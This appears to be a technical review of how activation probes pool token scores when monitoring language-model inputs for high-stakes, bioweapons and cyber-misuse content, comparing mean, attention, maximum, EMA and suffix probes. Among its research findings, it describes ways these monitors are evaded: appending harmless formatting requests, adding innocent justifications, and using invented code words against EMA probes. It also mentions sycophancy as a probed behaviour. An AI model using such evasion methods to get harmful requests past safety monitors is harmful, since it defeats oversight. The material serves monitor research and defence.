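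The training loss of a mean probe with a linear readout is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a false minimum. If one optimiser produces a clearly better probe than the other with the same pooling rule, the worse one probably stopped too early or had badly chosen settings.

The mean probe's optimizer affects how much attention appears to help. The eight-head probe beat the AdamW-trained mean probe on every MOSAIC dataset, but it beat the LBFGS-trained one only on most. On the remaining datasets, training the mean probe with LBFGS eliminated the apparent gain from attention pooling. An experiment that trained every probe with AdamW would have missed this, though that design might seem the fairest.

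The number of heads can also affect training. While the queries are near zero, all heads weight the tokens almost equally, so their value vectors add up to a single mean probe. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the gradient's size, so eight value vectors moving in the same direction shift their sum about eight times as far as one would. Extra heads could therefore help partly by speeding up slow training, even if they never learn to attend to different tokens. Trying several learning rates for the one-head probe would test this.

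The eight-head probe's advantage over the LBFGS-trained mean probe is harder to dismiss, because that baseline was well trained. The results may even understate how well the attention probes can perform, because EleutherAI trained them only with AdamW and for a quarter as many steps.

### Why a general probe can miss its own special case

Attention probes sometimes did worse than last-token probes on Neurons in a Haystack, although they should never do worse, because an attention probe can reproduce a last-token probe through its position bias.

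In practice, a finite bias is enough. If the tokens' logits differ only through the position bias, the last token of a long text gets about 1 − e^(−β) of the total weight, which is 63% for β = 1, 95% for β = 3 and 99.3% for β = 5. But at a learning rate of 0.001, a common default, 500 steps of AdamW would raise β from 0 to only about 0.5, which gives the last token 39%. Weight decay also pushes β toward zero, although EleutherAI's search included the option of no decay.

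More training steps would not necessarily solve the problem, because the loss of an attention probe is not convex. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) studied a formula equivalent to a one-head attention probe. They held the value vector fixed and trained the query by gradient descent. Under their assumptions, the query grows without limit during training, because no finite query can make softmax put all the weight on one token.

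Training can also give the query a direction that selects the wrong tokens. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that gradient descent can converge to a query that selects "locally optimal" tokens, which score better than certain neighbouring tokens but not necessarily better than all the others. Their guarantee that gradient descent finds the best token from any starting point covers only a single training text whose other tokens all score equally. Adding a position bias does not change the problem, because it is equivalent to adding one coordinate to the query's input.

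Even perfect training would guarantee only that the general probe fits its training data at least as well as the special case. An eight-head probe fits 16 vectors to predict a yes-or-no label, while a last-token probe fits one. On a small dataset, the extra vectors can fit noise and lower accuracy on new texts.

A later experiment shows the same failure with a much simpler rule. In *Pool Me Wisely*, Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) tested pooling rules on frozen models, including one that learns a weight for each position. When they used GPT-2's outputs to predict the next word of children's stories, the correct word was among the top ten predictions 54.0% of the time with learned weights and 84.6% with fixed last-token pooling. The learned rule could have matched last-token pooling by putting all its weight on the last position, but training did not find that solution. With Qwen 2.5,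 a newer model, the two rules performed about equally well, at 86.9% for learned weights and 86.6% for last-token pooling.

### What the heads attend to

EleutherAI measured how widely each head spreads its weights by calculating their entropy, −Σᵢ aᵢ ln aᵢ. This is zero if one token has all the weight and ln n if all n tokens in a text share it equally. Dividing by ln n makes texts of different lengths comparable. In a 100-token text, a head that divides its weight equally among 10 tokens has a ratio of ln 10 / ln 100 = 0.5.

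On both collections, the average ratio varied a lot between datasets and generally rose with the number of heads. The heads of an eight-head probe were therefore less selective on average than the single head of a one-head probe. The eight-head probe was still usually more accurate, so sharper selection by every head cannot explain its advantage.

The average does not show how individual heads behave. If one head has a ratio of 0.5 and seven stay near their uniform starting point, the average is about 0.94. Eight heads that each attend broadly to different parts of the text could produce the same average. The first probe would use one selective head plus a mean, while the second would combine eight different summaries. Reporting each head's entropy separately would distinguish the two cases.

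EleutherAI also looked at which tokens received the most weight in one-head probes and found the patterns only sometimes informative. On the biographies dataset, the probe attended to gender-related words. Attention weights show which tokens the probe uses, but not whether they raise or lower the score.

### Later tests on general text

Ennadir and colleagues also used Banking77, the dataset of customer questions to a bank that is part of MOSAIC. A classifier has to sort each question by what the customer wants. These are the accuracies in percent:

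| Frozen model | Last token | Mean | Learned position weights | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 45.5 | 86.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 83.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.8 | 88.2 | 89.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 45.1 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 51.1 |

Mean pooling beat the last token by a wide margin on every model, in line with EleutherAI's result on MOSAIC. Attention slightly beat mean pooling on the two smaller models and fell far behind on the two larger ones. On Llama3-8B, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 34 points between runs with the same model and data, which suggests unstable training rather than a lack of signal in the activations. The attention module here is larger than an attention probe because the tokens attend to a trained dictionary of vectors, so a probe with one query per head might train more reliably.

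The ranking of the fixed pooling rules changes again on other tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) classifies sentences by whether they concern environmental, social or governance matters. The last token worked best for environmental content, and the coordinate-wise maximum for the other two. The paper suggests that the environmental task is the easiest, so the last token's activation may already contain a good enough summary.

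The choice of pooling method matters less when the language model itself is trained for the task. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B reached an F1 of 0.864 with the mean and 0.853 with the last token on one dataset, and 0.851 and 0.866, respectively, on another. Fine-tuning can teach a model to gather the information the classifier needs at whichever position the classifier reads. A probe cannot do this because it uses activations the model computed for another purpose.

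## High-stakes conversations: six pooling rules with the same linear readout

On general text, the best fixed pooling rule varied between collections of datasets. McKenzie and colleagues ran the cleanest test of pooling for safety monitoring. Their six probes all score tokens with a weighted sum, read the same layer of the same model and are trained on the same texts. They differ in how they combine the token scores, so a nonlinear readout cannot explain why one does better than another. But each probe learns its own weights, so the comparison also includes the effect of the pooling rule on training.

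The probes are trained to detect high-stakes interactions, in which a language model's output or actions could have serious real-world consequences. An interaction can qualify without anyone intending harm, as some requests for medical or investment advice do. One training text is an urgent request for help judging whether a dam will fail.

### Training texts and test sets

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts. It first generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, while another teacher's school composting project is losing participants. GPT-4o then turned each situation into a short message, varying the language, tone, length and style. It also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and McKenzie and colleagues dropped messages with middling ratings or low confidence.

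Their first attempts had produced texts in which single words revealed whether the stakes were high or low. They trained a classifier on word counts alone to find these texts, and removed the most obvious cases. The classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data, and its most predictive words included "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes and "minor" and "simple" for low stakes.

The six test sets come from other sources. GPT-4o labelled them too, and McKenzie and colleagues again dropped the ambiguous texts and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes ones. They also rated 20 texts from each set, with two people rating each text. The last two columns show how often their ratings matched GPT-4o's labels and how often the two raters agreed with each other.

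| Test set | Contents | Texts | Average tokens | Match with GPT-4o | Match between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with an AI assistant, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | 89% | 80% |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 | 804 | 87% | 79% |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 | 93% | 85% |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | 84% | 78% |
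| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 | 92% | 85% |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour | 1,513 | 23 | 75% | 58% |

The test texts range from about a quarter to eight times the average length of the synthetic texts (99 tokens). Real traffic would also contain the ambiguous cases, so every probe would probably do worse on it than on these sets.

### A small lead for attention

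The attention, softmax-weighted and mean probes did best. The last-token probe did consistently poorly. The probes that used the maximum or the maximum of rolling means also did worse than the top three, and came close to them only on MTS Dialog.

McKenzie and colleagues show the six rules' results on each dataset in a bar chart. In the text, they report that the probes' AUROC was 0.95 on HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming. The attention probe had the highest average AUROC on the development sets, at more than 0.95, so they used it for most later experiments. It averaged 0.916 over the six test sets, where the softmax-weighted probe scored slightly higher. They describe attention's improvement over both softmax and the mean as small.

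Small differences between probes are hard to trust, because the chart's error bars cover only the variation between three training runs and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test texts. MTS Dialog has 43 texts of each kind, which at an AUROC of 0.95 gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 either way. It counts for a sixth of the average, as much as the 2,984 texts of HH-RLHF, so it adds about 0.008 of uncertainty to every probe's average. The margins on the differences between probes should be narrower, because all the probes score the same texts.

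The softmax-weighted rule's temperature of 5 also brings the leading rules closer together, because it keeps that rule close to the mean unless the scores are very spread out. The remaining gap is uncertain because McKenzie and colleagues trained all their probes with AdamW, which gave EleutherAI worse mean probes than LBFGS did. A better-trained mean probe might have closed some of that gap.

With fewer than about 100 training texts, the mean probe did better than the attention and softmax-weighted probes, which overtook it with more data. In Ilse and colleagues' experiment with bags of digit images, by contrast, attention had its clearest lead over the mean when training data were scarce. A single image decided the label in that experiment, so equal weights were a poor starting point. If evidence of high stakes is spread over many tokens, equal weights are already nearly right, and training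 a query adds little and makes the probe more likely to fit noise.

The choice among the leading pooling rules matters less than the training data. McKenzie and colleagues raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 by adding 32 labelled examples from the test dataset, and to more than 0.97 with 256.

Probes with an AUROC above 0.91 still make many errors at strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected about 43% of high-stakes cases, while Llama-3.3-70B detected about 55% when prompted to classify the conversation. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, with a larger model checking the conversations they flag.

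### Do stakes depend on the whole conversation?

McKenzie and colleagues explain the ranking by arguing that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, and that only the three leading rules take every token into account. The maximum rules give the most weight to the most alarming token or passage. On this reading, they did well on MTS Dialog because single words there determine whether a conversation is high-stakes, as one worrying symptom might in an otherwise routine consultation.

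The explanation fits the ranking, but "taking every token into account" is imprecise, because the last token's activation can also draw on everything before it, and the highest-scoring token's activation can draw on its context. The poor result for the last token therefore shows that its activation at layer 31 is a worse summary than an average over the text. The last token might have done better at a later layer, where the model would have had more chances to gather information. McKenzie and colleagues chose the layer by cross-validating an early probe design, and the layer curve they publish is for the mean probe.

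Training could also explain part of the maximum's deficit. The mean probe learns from roughly 800,000 training tokens at each step, while the maximum probe learns from only about 8,000, one per text. Neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information, so the maximum probe has less to learn from, but by less than a factor of 100. Taking the maximum over the trained mean probe's token scores would show how much of the deficit comes from training and how much from the verdict rule.

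*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* tests the same pooling rules on several behaviours in one model. On sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with a user's false claim, the two last-token probes and the attention probe did best, and the two mean probes did worst. The best last-token probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 on questions from a new domain. The replies in this test follow a template and differ mainly in the final word. On high-stakes conversations, the last-token probes did worst. This supports the view that evidence of high stakes is spread out, at least compared with evidence that sits in one known place.

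### "Emergency exit" and "jammer"

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote difficult prompts by hand to find where their attention probe fails. In one, a user has picked up a food delivery through emergency exit doors and asks whether that was very wrong. The probe classified this prompt as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency".

Word order helps explain this mistake. "Emergency" comes before "exit", so the activation at "emergency" cannot reflect that the phrase is about a door. The readout at that token depends only on the word and the earlier text about a food delivery, and it was trained on data in which "emergency" usually indicated high stakes. Later tokens could offset its score, but only if the pooling rule gives them enough weight. Deleting the word is an imperfect test of this explanation because it also changes the activations of every later token.

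The "jammer" prompt fails in the opposite direction. The readout gave the suspicious word a high score, but the pooling gave more weight to "research" and "purposes". Adding an innocent reason for a request can therefore lower the prompt's score without changing the suspicious word's score.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the pooling rule. Suppose "jammer" has a value of 6, the 19 other words each have a value of −1, and a text counts as high-stakes if its score is above 0. Suppose also that "research" and "purposes" have query logits 4 higher than the rest.

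| Pooling rule | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.65 | Low stakes |
| Attention | −0.94 | Low stakes |
| Softmax-weighted, temperature 5 | 0.23 | High stakes |
| Maximum | 6 | High stakes |

The maximum would flag this prompt, but it would also flag the emergency exit if "emergency" had the same value as "jammer". The mean would flag neither. No fixed rule in the table can get both right if the two texts contain the same set of token scores, because these rules use only the scores. An attention probe can in principle, because its query is applied to the activations themselves and could learn to give weight to "exit" and ignore "research". The two prompts show that training on 8,000 synthetic texts did not reliably produce this advantage.

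Attention didn't prevent dilution either. A request for instructions on harassing people in the street got a lower score when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. Jokes about serious matters sometimes lowered the score too, but that may be more a failure of the readout, or of the language model's understanding, than of the pooling.

### Text length and label noise

Text length alone does not explain the ranking of the rules. If it did, dilution should hurt the mean most on ToolACE and MT Samples, where texts average about 800 tokens. Noise should hurt the maximum most on the same two sets, and least on Aya Redteaming, where prompts average 23 tokens. But the maximum rules came close to the leaders only on MTS Dialog, which is in the middle with an average of 328 tokens.

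Variation in length within a dataset also matters, because a maximum tends to rank longer texts higher whatever they contain. Lengths in MTS Dialog vary widely (mean 328 tokens, standard deviation 364), so the maximum should do poorly there. Its good result may be due to chance, since a bias towards long texts would help if longer consultations are more often about serious illness. Comparing the rules on high-stakes and low-stakes texts of matched length would show whether length explains the result.

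These test sets also provide little evidence about dilution in very long inputs, because the highest average length is about 800 tokens and no text exceeds 4,000.

Errors in the labels are a different concern, because they affect every rule at once. If a share ε of the labels in a balanced test set is wrong at random, a probe with a true AUROC of A will appear to have

A(1 − 2ε) + ε

If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong at random, any true gap between two probes is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 10% of labels wrong, a gap of 0.05 would look like 0.04. Random label errors at that rate cannot hide a large advantage for attention pooling over mean pooling.

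The same formula caps the apparent AUROC at 1 − ε. A score of 0.90 on Aya Redteaming is therefore possible only if at most about 10% of the labels are wrong in this random way, but the human raters disagreed with GPT-4o on 25% of the texts they checked. They checked so few texts that the true rate of disagreement could be close to 12%. If it is much higher, either the raters made many of the mistakes or the disagreements are not random from the probe's point of view. Non-random disagreement is plausible because GPT-4o also labelled the training texts, so a probe could learn GPT-4o's particular idea of high stakes and score well on texts that people would judge differently. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

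They also write that probes do worse on datasets where people agree less, but their two fully held-out sets don't fit that pattern. On Aya Redteaming, which has the lowest agreement, the probes beat every language-model monitor except those based on Llama-3.3-70B. On Mental Health, where agreement was among the highest, they did worse than nearly all the monitors. Many of the false alarms there were on very short posts such as "What's the schedule?", which leave little to pool. On ToolACE, the probes instead missed high-stakes cases, because the stakes can depend on facts outside the text, which no rule for weighting tokens can recover. For instance, a routine stock price matters more if an agent supplies it to a trading company.

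### Smaller models and later reruns

McKenzie and colleagues also trained attention probes on two smaller models. The average AUROC was 0.887 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.913 with Google's Gemma-3-27B, against 0.916 with Llama-3.3-70B. They didn't repeat the comparison of pooling rules on the smaller models, so although attention probes work at all three sizes, we don't know whether attention would rank the same against the other rules.

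*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* later varied the pooling on Llama-3.1-8B, training on 3,000 of the synthetic texts and testing on HH-RLHF. On held-out synthetic texts, attention pooling scored 0.996 and mean pooling 0.993. On HH-RLHF the order reversed, with 0.774 for the mean and 0.755 for attention, while the two last-token probes scored 0.687 and 0.686. The reversal is consistent with the attention query having learned token weights that suit single synthetic messages but not real conversations with several turns. But the gap is only 0.019, and the paper reports it for one dataset and one model.

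Changing which tokens were pooled may also have helped the mean probe. Chat models surround each message with fixed formatting tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training text. The paper excluded them from pooling because they diluted the signal. An attention probe can learn to ignore these tokens, but a mean probe includes them unless they are removed first. If the probes in the original experiment pooled over formatting tokens, part of attention's small lead there might come from ignoring them.

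All the scores on HH-RLHF were much lower than in the original experiment. The paper suggests model size as the reason, but size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the original 8B probe had scored only 0.755 on HH-RLHF, it would have needed to average 0.913 on the other five sets to reach its overall average of 0.887. That is slightly above the 70B probe's average on those five, about 0.909. The smaller training set, the different layer and the excluded tokens could all have contributed.

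*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* also reran the comparison, adding window-based probes on all six test sets, and found that the existing methods performed fairly similarly.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) kept the pooling fixed and varied the training data. It used softmax-weighted linear probes on Gemma-3-27B and tested them on four of the six test sets, leaving out Mental Health and Aya Redteaming. When the prompts for generating synthetic texts described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, the probes did not improve noticeably beyond 110 to 170 training texts.

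Checkervarty also trained the same kind of probe on texts from the four test sets and tested it on held-out texts. The average AUROC rose to 0.981, which leaves little room for learned pooling or a nonlinear readout to improve on a linear readout with fixed pooling when the training texts match the test. Part of that score may come from quirks of each dataset that would not help elsewhere. Two probes with AUROCs near 0.981 could also differ considerably in how many cases they catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

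## Bioweapons prompts: the same linear weights under two pooling rules

McKenzie and colleagues trained separate weights for each pooling rule. In a study Anthropic published in June 2025, Cunningham and colleagues instead trained one linear probe and applied two pooling rules to its token scores, so any difference in performance must come from the pooling rule.

Using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller language model, to screen the prompts sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the running cost. The researchers wanted to reduce that cost, so they asked how much of the screening a probe could do almost for free. Their probes use only the prompt, not the model's answer.

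### Synthetic training prompts, human attacks

The training data follow the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A constitution lists permitted and restricted topics, and a language model writes queries on each one. Automatic transformations then disguise the queries by translating or paraphrasing them, or by wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Cunningham and colleagues used an early version of this dataset, with about 70,000 prompts. Half of them are attempts to get information about making bioweapons.

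About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts are transformed versions of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, and some of the transformations do not occur in the training data. Because these prompts reuse the same questions, they are less varied than their number suggests. Another 2,500 came from people trying to break through an earlier set of classifiers. Sharma and colleagues had offered up to $15,000 to anyone who succeeded, and about 183 people made a serious attempt. Cunningham and colleagues kept the prompts for which a classifier labeled the model's answer harmful.

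The harmless test prompts include OR-Bench, a collection with many hard negatives, most of which have nothing to do with weapons.

A commercial product needs a low false positive rate, so Cunningham and colleagues use log-space AUROC over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Random guessing scores far below 0.5 on this metric. It catches only 1% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and over the full range it gets about 0.02 of the largest possible area.

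### The exponential moving average

Cunningham and colleagues fitted the weights w of their mean probe by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.

The exponential moving average (EMA) probe uses the same weights but applies them to every token xₜ separately. A sigmoid σ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, and a running average then combines it with what came before:

sₜ = σ(w·xₜ)

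EMAₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·EMAₜ₋₁, starting from EMA₀ = 0

The score of the prompt is the largest value that EMAₜ reaches anywhere in the text. Here is the rule on two invented texts of six tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, w·x | −2.2 | −1.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| After the sigmoid | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moving average | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.51 | **0.66** | 0.38 | 0.24 |
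| Harmless text, w·x | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| After the sigmoid | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Moving average | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 | **0.40** |

Under the EMA rule, the harmful text scores 0.66 and the harmless one 0.40. The mean probe averages w·x first, which gives −0.73 for the harmful text and −0.4 for the harmless one. After the sigmoid, these become 0.32 and 0.40, so the mean probe wrongly scores the harmless text higher.

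The rule is much closer to a maximum than to a mean, despite its name. The current token has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, so the latest four tokens carry 94% of the total weight. If harmful tokens score 1 and all others 0, a single harmful token brings the average to 0.5, two in a row to 0.75 and five in a row to 0.97. McKenzie and colleagues' 40-token window would need 39 harmful tokens to reach 0.97. Setting the current token's weight to 1 would turn the rule into a plain maximum. Cunningham and colleagues chose 0.5 because it did best in preliminary experiments.

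The sigmoid before the averaging is a second, smaller difference from the mean probe. It limits how much one outlier token can contribute, since even a very large w·x counts as at most 1. The sigmoid makes each token's score nonlinear, but the score still depends on the activation only through w·x.

An EMA probe takes a maximum over the text, and in a language model that reads from left to right, later text cannot change earlier activations. An attacker therefore cannot lower the EMA score by adding text to the end of a prompt, although harmless padding there can lower a mean score. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues appended each of three requests for academic formatting, such as an abstract of at most 150 words, to 300 prompts that their bioweapons probes had confidently flagged. Almost all of the 900 resulting prompts then scored as harmless.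 An EMA probe would have kept whatever score it had reached before the formatting request began. Text placed before the harmful request could still lower the score, because it changes the activations that follow.

The same property means that extra length can only raise a harmless prompt's chance of triggering a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues later found that the EMA rule flagged 13.55% of very long harmless prompts to Gemini, compared with 0.5% for the mean.

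### From below the smallest classifier to above the second smallest

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues trained dedicated classifiers of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The largest, XL, is the same size as the model whose prompts they screen. In a separate detector, they retrained only the last layer of the XL model. They plot each detector's log-space AUROC and describe the order in the text. The table lists the detectors from weakest to strongest, leaving out the full XL classifiers.

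| Detector | Approximate cost, as % of the main model |
|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1 |
| XS classifier | 0.6 |
| S classifier | 2 |
| EMA probe | 0.1 |
| Suffix probe, about level with EMA | 3 |
| M classifier | 9 |
| L classifier | 25 |
| XL with one layer retrained, about level with L | 4.25 |

(The costs of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential.)

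Changing the pooling rule raised the probe's performance from below that of the XS classifier to above that of the S classifier. A dedicated classifier would have to more than triple in size to improve as much. A lucky training run cannot explain the gain, because both versions of the probe use the same weights.

The switch to the maximum could have hurt performance, as it did for the last-token directions in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The difference is probably that weights fitted under the mean have to give somewhat meaningful scores at every position, while weights fitted at the last token may give scores that mean little elsewhere.

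Cunningham and colleagues attribute the mean's poor result to dilution in long prompts. This is plausible because many jailbreaks bury a short request in a long story or template. However, they don't break the results down by prompt length, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also don't separate the human attacks from the transformed questions. That split might matter, because Bricken and colleagues found that taking the maximum of each coordinate over the text beat using the last token on synthetic bioweapons prompts, but the last token did better on prompts written by people. They were not sure why, but suspected that the maximum made it easier to fit quirks of the synthetic data.

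The training may also have put the mean at a slight disadvantage. Cunningham and colleagues penalized large weights 100 times more strongly for this probe than for the suffix probe, because the EMA rule applies the weights to single tokens, whose scores vary far more than averages do. With larger weights, the sigmoid would map many tokens so close to 0 or 1 that they could no longer be distinguished. This penalty strength had worked best in their earlier experiment on similar data. If it was best specifically for the EMA rule, a mean probe with its own setting might have narrowed the gap.

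Still, the result seems to be the opposite of what McKenzie and colleagues found on high-stakes conversations, where the mean beat both maximum rules. The task could explain the difference, since a request for help with a pathogen may sit in a single sentence. But training could also explain it, because McKenzie and colleagues trained their maximum probes with the maximum, whereas the EMA probe was trained with the mean and used the maximum only at test time. Neither study tried the other's setup, so both explanations remain possible.

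### Letting the model do the pooling

The suffix probe reads only one token, at the end of added text meant to make the model represent the relevant information there. Cunningham and colleagues append to the prompt a paragraph asking the model to review the dialogue for information enabling biological harm. The paragraph warns that such content may be disguised as fiction or written in code words, such as "cake recipe" for "anthrax". It ends with the start of an answer, "The dialog was", and the probe reads the activation at "was".

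A language model uses that activation to predict the next word, which should be either "harmful" or "not". To predict it well, the model has to combine evidence from the whole prompt. Its attention layers do this in much the way an attention probe does, but the model has many such layers, and they needed no extra training for this purpose. The probe itself is linear.

The suffix probe performed about as well as the EMA probe, so the model's own attention can replace an explicit pooling rule, but this takes more compute. The suffix is about 90 words long, perhaps 120 tokens, and the model has to process all of them before it can start its answer. That adds 12% to the length of a 1,000-token prompt and 1.2% to that of a 10,000-token prompt. The EMA rule adds almost no computation in either case.

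The suffix result is less clean evidence about pooling than the EMA result. The suffix probe has its own weights, and further layers of the model, each with its own nonlinear network, lie between the prompt and the final token. The model could be computing something about the prompt that no single token encoded linearly, rather than just collecting what the tokens already encoded. If so, the extra computation gave no visible advantage over a running average of linear scores.

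Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested the same idea at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. They used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for violence, harassment and other restricted content, along with one dataset of correct and incorrect answers and one of film reviews. A linear probe on the last token detected the target content better with the question added than without it, especially when there were few training examples. Putting the question only after the passage worked almost as well as putting it both before and after. It also takes less compute when monitoring for several kinds of content, because the model can process the passage once and then each short question separately.

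Tillman and Mossing's second remedy was to re-express the activations with a sparse autoencoder and take the maximum of each latent over the text. This also beat the plain last-token probe on most tasks. On harassment, the one task where they report combining both remedies, the combination did not substantially beat the autoencoder with the maximum alone. As in the two-by-two grid, this suggests that both changes fixed the same problem. It also fits their hypothesis that the question makes the model collect the signal at the last token, while the maximum collects it directly. Film reviews were an exception consistent with this hypothesis, because the last token seemed to hold most of the signal already, and taking the maximum over all tokens made detection worse when there was little training data.

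### A first filter

The EMA probe's low compute use matters most when the probe selects which prompts a stronger classifier reads. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the compute for such a pair as the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of harmless prompts that reach it. If the second stage is the XL classifier and the pair may use 10% of that classifier's compute, an EMA probe can pass on 9.9% of harmless prompts, but a suffix probe can pass on only 7%. This is why the EMA probe did better as a first stage, although the two probes performed about equally on their own. Pairing it with the XL classifier took less than a tenth of the compute of the XL classifier alone, without a significant loss of performance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later described a production-grade system with a linear probe as its first stage.

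### Nonlinear probes, learned pooling and adaptive attackers

Cunningham and colleagues measured the gain from one fixed pooling rule. They did not test an MLP probe or an attention probe, so their result does not show whether a nonlinear readout would add to that gain or whether a trained query would exceed it. Bricken and colleagues had suggested attention pooling as a next step for the same kind of data.

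The retrained layer comes closest to filling the gap. It did much better than either good probe, used only slightly more compute than the suffix probe, and was given the same appended question. But retraining changed both the layer's attention, which pools, and its MLP, which is nonlinear. The layer also has far more trained parameters than a linear probe. Retraining only the attention, and then only the MLP, would have started to separate the effects of pooling and nonlinearity.

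The human attackers in the test set were targeting Claude 3.5 models behind other classifiers, not any of the detectors compared here, and the probes read activations from a Claude 3 model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they read from the same model that the attacker is manipulating. An attacker who knew the EMA rule would gain nothing by padding the end of a prompt. The better strategy would be to keep every short run of tokens from scoring high, for instance by using an invented code throughout. The reported results don't measure how hard that is.

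## Cyber-misuse prompts to Gemini: attention, maximum and windowed pooling

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with attention probes that contain an MLP, on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cyber misuse is hard to monitor because attackers and people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions.

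The texts are also far longer than those in the earlier experiments. The long harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, over a thousand times the highest average in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets.

### Short prompts for training, very long ones for testing

The training set has 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. None is long, because loading the activations of million-token prompts makes training much more expensive. A validation set of other short attacks and ordinary prompts serves to choose each probe's threshold. The nine test sets cover many situations that the validation set lacks:

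| Test set | Contents | Weight in total error |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary | Coding prompts from users | 25 |
| Long ordinary | Coding prompts before or after whole code repositories | 25 |
| Short hard negatives | Harmless questions about security | 1 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic conversations about security that stay harmless | 1 |
| Short attacks | Harmful requests of under 10,000 tokens | 1 |
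| Long attacks | Harmful requests before, after or between code repositories | 1 |
| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic conversations that become harmful | 1 |
| Jailbreaks | Short attacks disguised by published methods | 1 |
| Rewritten attacks | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro worked into stories | 1 |

The weights follow from how Kramár and colleagues combine the errors. Their published totals match

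total error = (5M + 2H + 50O) / 57

where M is the average share of attacks missed over the five attack sets, H is the average false positive rate on the two sets of hard negatives, and O is the average false positive rate on the two sets of ordinary prompts. One percentage point of false alarms on long ordinary prompts therefore costs as much as 25 points of missed long attacks. They chose this weighting because real attacks are very rare.

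They trained each probe from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. This usually helped only a little. For the median architecture, the chosen seed's test error was 0.3 points lower than the median seed's.

Some of the test sets are small. All but one of the miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, so that set probably has 231 prompts. By the same reasoning, there are only 61 multi-turn hard negatives, so each one that a probe flags adds 1.6 percentage points to that probe's false positive rate.

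### MultiMax and windowed attention

All the attention-type probes here pass each token's activation through an MLP with two layers of width 100 before pooling. The attention probe then applies its queries and values to yⱼ, the MLP's output at token j, instead of to the activation.

Kramár and colleagues introduce a probe called MultiMax, which drops the queries and takes a separate maximum for each head:

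score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Each head has its own value vector vₕ, so different heads can select different tokens. Because each head takes a maximum over tokens, other tokens do little to dilute its output, but the output tends to rise as the text gets longer.

The windowed attention probe combines attention with McKenzie and colleagues' maximum of rolling means. For each stretch of 10 tokens, a head computes

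v̄ₜ = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

and the probe takes the largest v̄ₜ in the text. The token weights sum to 1 within each window, so text outside the window has no influence on them.

Suppose one token in a ten-token window has a value of 4 and the other nine have values of −1. A plain rolling mean gives −0.5. If the query gives that token a logit 5 higher than the others, it gets 94% of the weight and the score is 3.7, close to the maximum of 4. If the logits are equal, the score stays at −0.5. The query can therefore preserve one important token or suppress an isolated false alarm, while a plain mean or maximum can do only one of these.

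Neither ordinary nor windowed attention requires storing all the earlier activations. When a new token arrives, the ordinary attention average A becomes A + β(v·y − A), where β is the new token's share of the total weight so far. The windowed version needs only the last 10 tokens' scores and the highest window score so far.

### What changed between the probes

The table shows four of the probes. The last row applies the error formula without the two long-prompt sets. All figures are percentages.

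| Error | Linear, mean | Linear, EMA | MLP, attention | MLP, windowed attention |
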